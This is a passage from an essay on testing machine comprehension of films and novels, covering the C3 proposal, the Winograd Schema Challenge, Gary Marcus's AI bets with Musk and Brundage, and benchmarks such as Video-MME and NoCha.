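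*Is a picture of a bird a bird?* (Parrish, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which ten people submitted 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label. At least 19 people judged each pair, and the paper counted it as clear if two thirds of them agreed and ambiguous otherwise. It found 38.5 per cent of the pairs ambiguous. Of the clear pairs, 10.8 per cent fooled all six image-recognition models tested, and 27 per cent fooled none. Contestants could choose among 23 labels, but about a quarter of the pairs used the label "bird".

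The contest turned up hard cases, but they were unevenly spread, and people often disagreed about the right answer. A game with one reader and one judge would miss much of that disagreement, which strengthens the case for the version Paritosh explored in 2015, with groups of readers.

It is less clear what to do with questions that people disagree about. Paritosh (2021) argued in *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* that test collections are less reliable because they contain too few of the ambiguous cases that occur in the real world. C3, however, was meant for questions that people can answer reliably. One of Paritosh and Marcus's own example questions is whether the CIA director in a spy thriller was good or evil. Readers might well disagree about that, and a test that kept only questions with an agreed answer would then have to leave it out.

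## What became of the proposal, and can machines now pass?

Nobody appears to have published a run of the game or a finished C3 question set for any document, though somebody may have tried it privately. The comprehension challenge survived mainly in two bets that Marcus later offered on the future of AI, which still used films and novels but no longer involved crowdsourcing.

### The only event of the Turing Championships

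Only one of the four events Marcus had described, the Winograd Schema Challenge, seems to have taken place as planned. It ran in New York in July 2016, at the conference of IJCAI, the association Rossi had led. The programme, *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists it alongside contests on general video games, Angry Birds and recommending shops. The conference had no comprehension challenge, construction challenge or science exam.

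The first round consisted of 60 pronoun disambiguation problems, which resemble Winograd schemas but lack the twin sentence with a changed word. A program needed 90 per cent to reach the second round, which would have used actual schemas. According to the results posted with the schema collection of Levesque and colleagues, the best of four contestants, Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China, scored 58 per cent. There was no second round and nobody won a prize. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, count six systems instead of four, perhaps because some contestants entered more than one.

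The organisers offered the contest again at the AAAI conference in 2018. Nuance later ended its sponsorship, and Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promotes the challenge, says the $25,000 prize is no longer available.

Language models beat the test soon afterwards. In "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge", Vid Kocijan and four co-authors, including Davis and Marcus, recount that several systems had scored above 90 per cent by 2019. Their developers had trained them on huge amounts of text and then on problems of the same kind. These models had learned much richer patterns than the simple word statistics the schemas were designed to defeat. Every schema also has the same format, so researchers could practise on it for years. C3 would have been harder to prepare for, since each test would have a new document and its own questions.

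### From a question set to a bet

In late May 2022, Elon Musk told Jack Dorsey on Twitter that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus drafted a $100,000 bet against that prediction. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched his stake, and other supporters soon raised the pool to $500,000. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) lists five tasks that Marcus had compiled with Ernest Davis. Musk would win if AI could do three of them.

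The first task was to watch films and explain accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what motivates them. The second was to read novels and reliably answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text. The other three were cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet on its website, but Musk never replied.

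On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage agreed to bet against Marcus on the progress of AI. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October after six years, expected much faster progress than Marcus did. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The two left out cooking and all other physical tasks so that the result would not depend on robots.

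The film task had grown since 2022. The AI must now watch a mainstream film it has not seen before, without reading reviews, follow the plot twists and "know when to laugh". It must summarise the film without spoilers or made-up details, and answer questions about the characters, their conflicts and motives, and how these changed. The task on novels adds that the books should be new.

| | C3, 2016 | Offer to Musk, 2022 | Bet with Brundage, 2024 |
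|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Any new document, from a photograph to a novel | Films and novels | Unseen mainstream films and new novels |
| Questions | Pooled from many runs of the game | A few general examples | A few general examples |
| Standard | What the norming population would understand | Accurate and reliable answers | Reliable answers; for novels, points clear to ordinary people |
| Pass mark | None set | Three tasks of five | Eight tasks of ten |

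Some of the 2016 design survives in the wording. The ban on reviews serves the same purpose as C3's use of new documents, and "ordinary people" are a very loose norming population. But there is no longer a procedure for finding the questions. The Brundage bet leaves that to a panel that both men must approve, which has broad discretion, can consult anyone and may have months to decide. Two panels could ask different questions about the same film and reach different verdicts, which is close to Levesque and colleagues' objection to the Turing test.

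The additions do fill some gaps in C3. A program has few chances to invent events when it answers a fixed list of questions, but many when it writes a summary, and anybody who has seen the film can spot them. To leave out spoilers, the program has to work out what somebody who hasn't seen the film would rather not know. Knowing when to laugh tests timing, and an organiser could check it against the laughter of a cinema audience.

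### What the Brundage bet can settle

The result of the bet will be weak evidence about comprehension. Brundage could win with AI systems that fail both the film task and the novel task, since completing the other eight would be enough. He could also lose even if AI did both perfectly, because the last four tasks are extremely hard. These are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making Nobel-level scientific discoveries and formalising proofs. Brundage would need two of them even if AI could do everything else on the list.

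Early forecasts fit this reading. By January 2025, 54 forecasters had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the forecasting website Metaculus, and they gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. Yet forecasters on the same site saw a 99 per cent chance that AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030. The deadlines differ, but the most likely explanation is that forecasters doubted AI would produce the prize-winning books and discoveries and were nearly certain it would be able to answer questions about novels. These figures are almost two years old and predate most of the progress that the two sides now argue about.

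The loser would give money to a charity of the winner's choice, with Marcus staking $2,000 and Brundage $20,000. At those odds, Brundage would have to be about 91 per cent sure of winning for the bet to make financial sense. But both men have pledged to donate their own amount whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charities.

### "Approximately zero"

Looking back on 2025, Marcus wrote that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks "(or maybe any)". In an earlier essay on Musk's forecasts, he had allowed that some tasks on his lists might be done by the end of 2025, but not all of them.

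On 31 August 2026 Musk posted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Two days later Marcus (2026) replied in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that, of the ten tasks, the number AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". His first example of what machines still struggle with was avoiding making things up.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra the next day. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term. Such a vague claim is hard to refute, but a list of tasks at least gives both sides something to check.

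In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the new model impressive and probably a genuine advance, but expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He noted that sceptics had not received early access. He wanted to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the ten tasks, and said that no AI had yet succeeded at one as far as he knew.

That last remark is about successes Marcus has heard of, whereas the bet is about what is feasible. Marcus and Brundage agreed that a task should count if AI could do it at modest cost, and suggested a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. They also agreed not to count a task as failed "simply because no system happens to have addressed" it. Few people have a commercial reason to make a model watch a new comedy and summarise it without spoilers. So Marcus could be right that nobody has shown him a success,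 while a panel applying the bet's rules would already pass several tasks.

Scores of zero look particularly doubtful for two of the tasks. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. ARC Prize tests something similar with ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. In a post that Marcus reproduced, ARC Prize reported that Astra scored 63 per cent, or 99 per cent with different software around the model, and beat human performance on 96 per cent of the levels. These games are much simpler than most commercial ones, so the result doesn't complete the task, but it is hard to describe as no progress.

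The other task is translating proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it, Davis helped to narrow it to 20 papers that rely only on theorems in the formal libraries or a short step away from them. The AI has to get all 20 right. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 250,000 pages long and relied heavily on the proof-checking language Lean. Translating an ordinary published paper is a different and much smaller job.

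Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude could use the proof checker Lean and a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that didn't carry over to much else. He did not return to the ten tasks, but his argument is relevant to understanding films and novels. No software can check an explanation of why a character betrayed a friend, so success in mathematics is weak evidence that a machine can answer that kind of question.

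Marcus's critics can point to the record of sceptical forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow. This record is a reason to distrust confident predictions of failure by the end of 2027, although it isn't evidence of what a model understands of a particular film today.

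### Would a transcript be enough?

A more direct objection to "zero" is that anyone can give a language model a film's transcript and ask who the characters are and what they want, and models have answered such questions well for some time. This objection applies strongly to Marcus's sample questions because most of the conflict in a drama comes out in what people say.

It does not fully meet either version of the test. The film task requires the AI to watch the film, and a transcript leaves out details such as a look between two characters or a gun left on a table. In C3, the transcript would count as a different document, and people who had only read it would produce a different whiteboard. Recaps are again a problem if the film is famous, because the model was probably trained on dozens of them. A fair trial would need a film released after training ended.

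Tests with real video give some idea of how much the pictures add. In 2024 Chaoyou Fu and colleagues released Video-MME, which asks three multiple-choice questions about each of 900 online videos, lasting from 11 seconds to an hour. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 75 per cent right without subtitles and about 81 per cent with them, so it was getting much of what it needed from the images. In May 2025 Google reported 84.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

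Like C3, Video-MME uses a broad range of material. It also removed questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro could answer from the wording alone, so software did the guesser's job. But three questions per video are far too few to cover an hour of footage, and researchers chose them. The videos were also already public. Without a human score, it is unclear whether 85 per cent is better or worse than an attentive viewer would do.

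"Movie Facts and Fibs", a test from 2025, is closer to what Marcus had in mind. It contains over 850 pairs of statements about more than 50 full-length films. One statement in each pair is true and the other is plausible but false. They cover motives, emotions, causes and the order of events, and focus on moments that people remember without rewatching the film. People did clearly better than the best models of the time. But the films carry open licences, so the test excludes the new mainstream releases that the Brundage bet requires.

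### New novels and the meaning of "reliably"

The test most similar to C3 is NoCha, which Marzena Karpinska and colleagues published in 2024 to measure how well models understand novels. They recruited readers of recently published fiction to write pairs of claims about it, one true and one false, that differed as little as possible. The readers wrote 1,001 pairs about 67 books. A model received the whole book and judged each claim separately. It scored only if it judged both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

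Human readers got about 97 per cent of the pairs right, and the best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8 per cent. Models did much better when a single sentence was enough to judge a claim than when they had to consider the whole book. They also often gave wrong explanations for correct verdicts, a fault that would show up in free answers but not in true-or-false ones.

Like the 2016 proposal, NoCha uses new books, ordinary readers and a human standard. It has no guesser, and nothing encouraged its readers to cover a whole book. Each book received about 15 pairs of claims on average. The readers were also trying to write claims that a model would get wrong, so NoCha probably has few of the obvious questions that Paritosh and Marcus wanted.

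GPT-4o came out in May 2024, more than two years before GPT-6 Astra, and its score is no better a guide to current models than XLNet's. The same is true of the 2025 film results. But unlike the bets, these tests measure how well people do.

The novel task sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". Suppose a panel asks 40 questions about a new novel and fails the AI for a single mistake. If mistakes are independent, an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time will answer all 40 correctly in only about 13 per cent of attempts. A person who is right 97 per cent of the time would do so in only about 30 per cent, so most careful readers would fail too. The panel could instead use a norming population, giving the same 40 questions to people who had just read the book and requiring the AI to do as well as they did.
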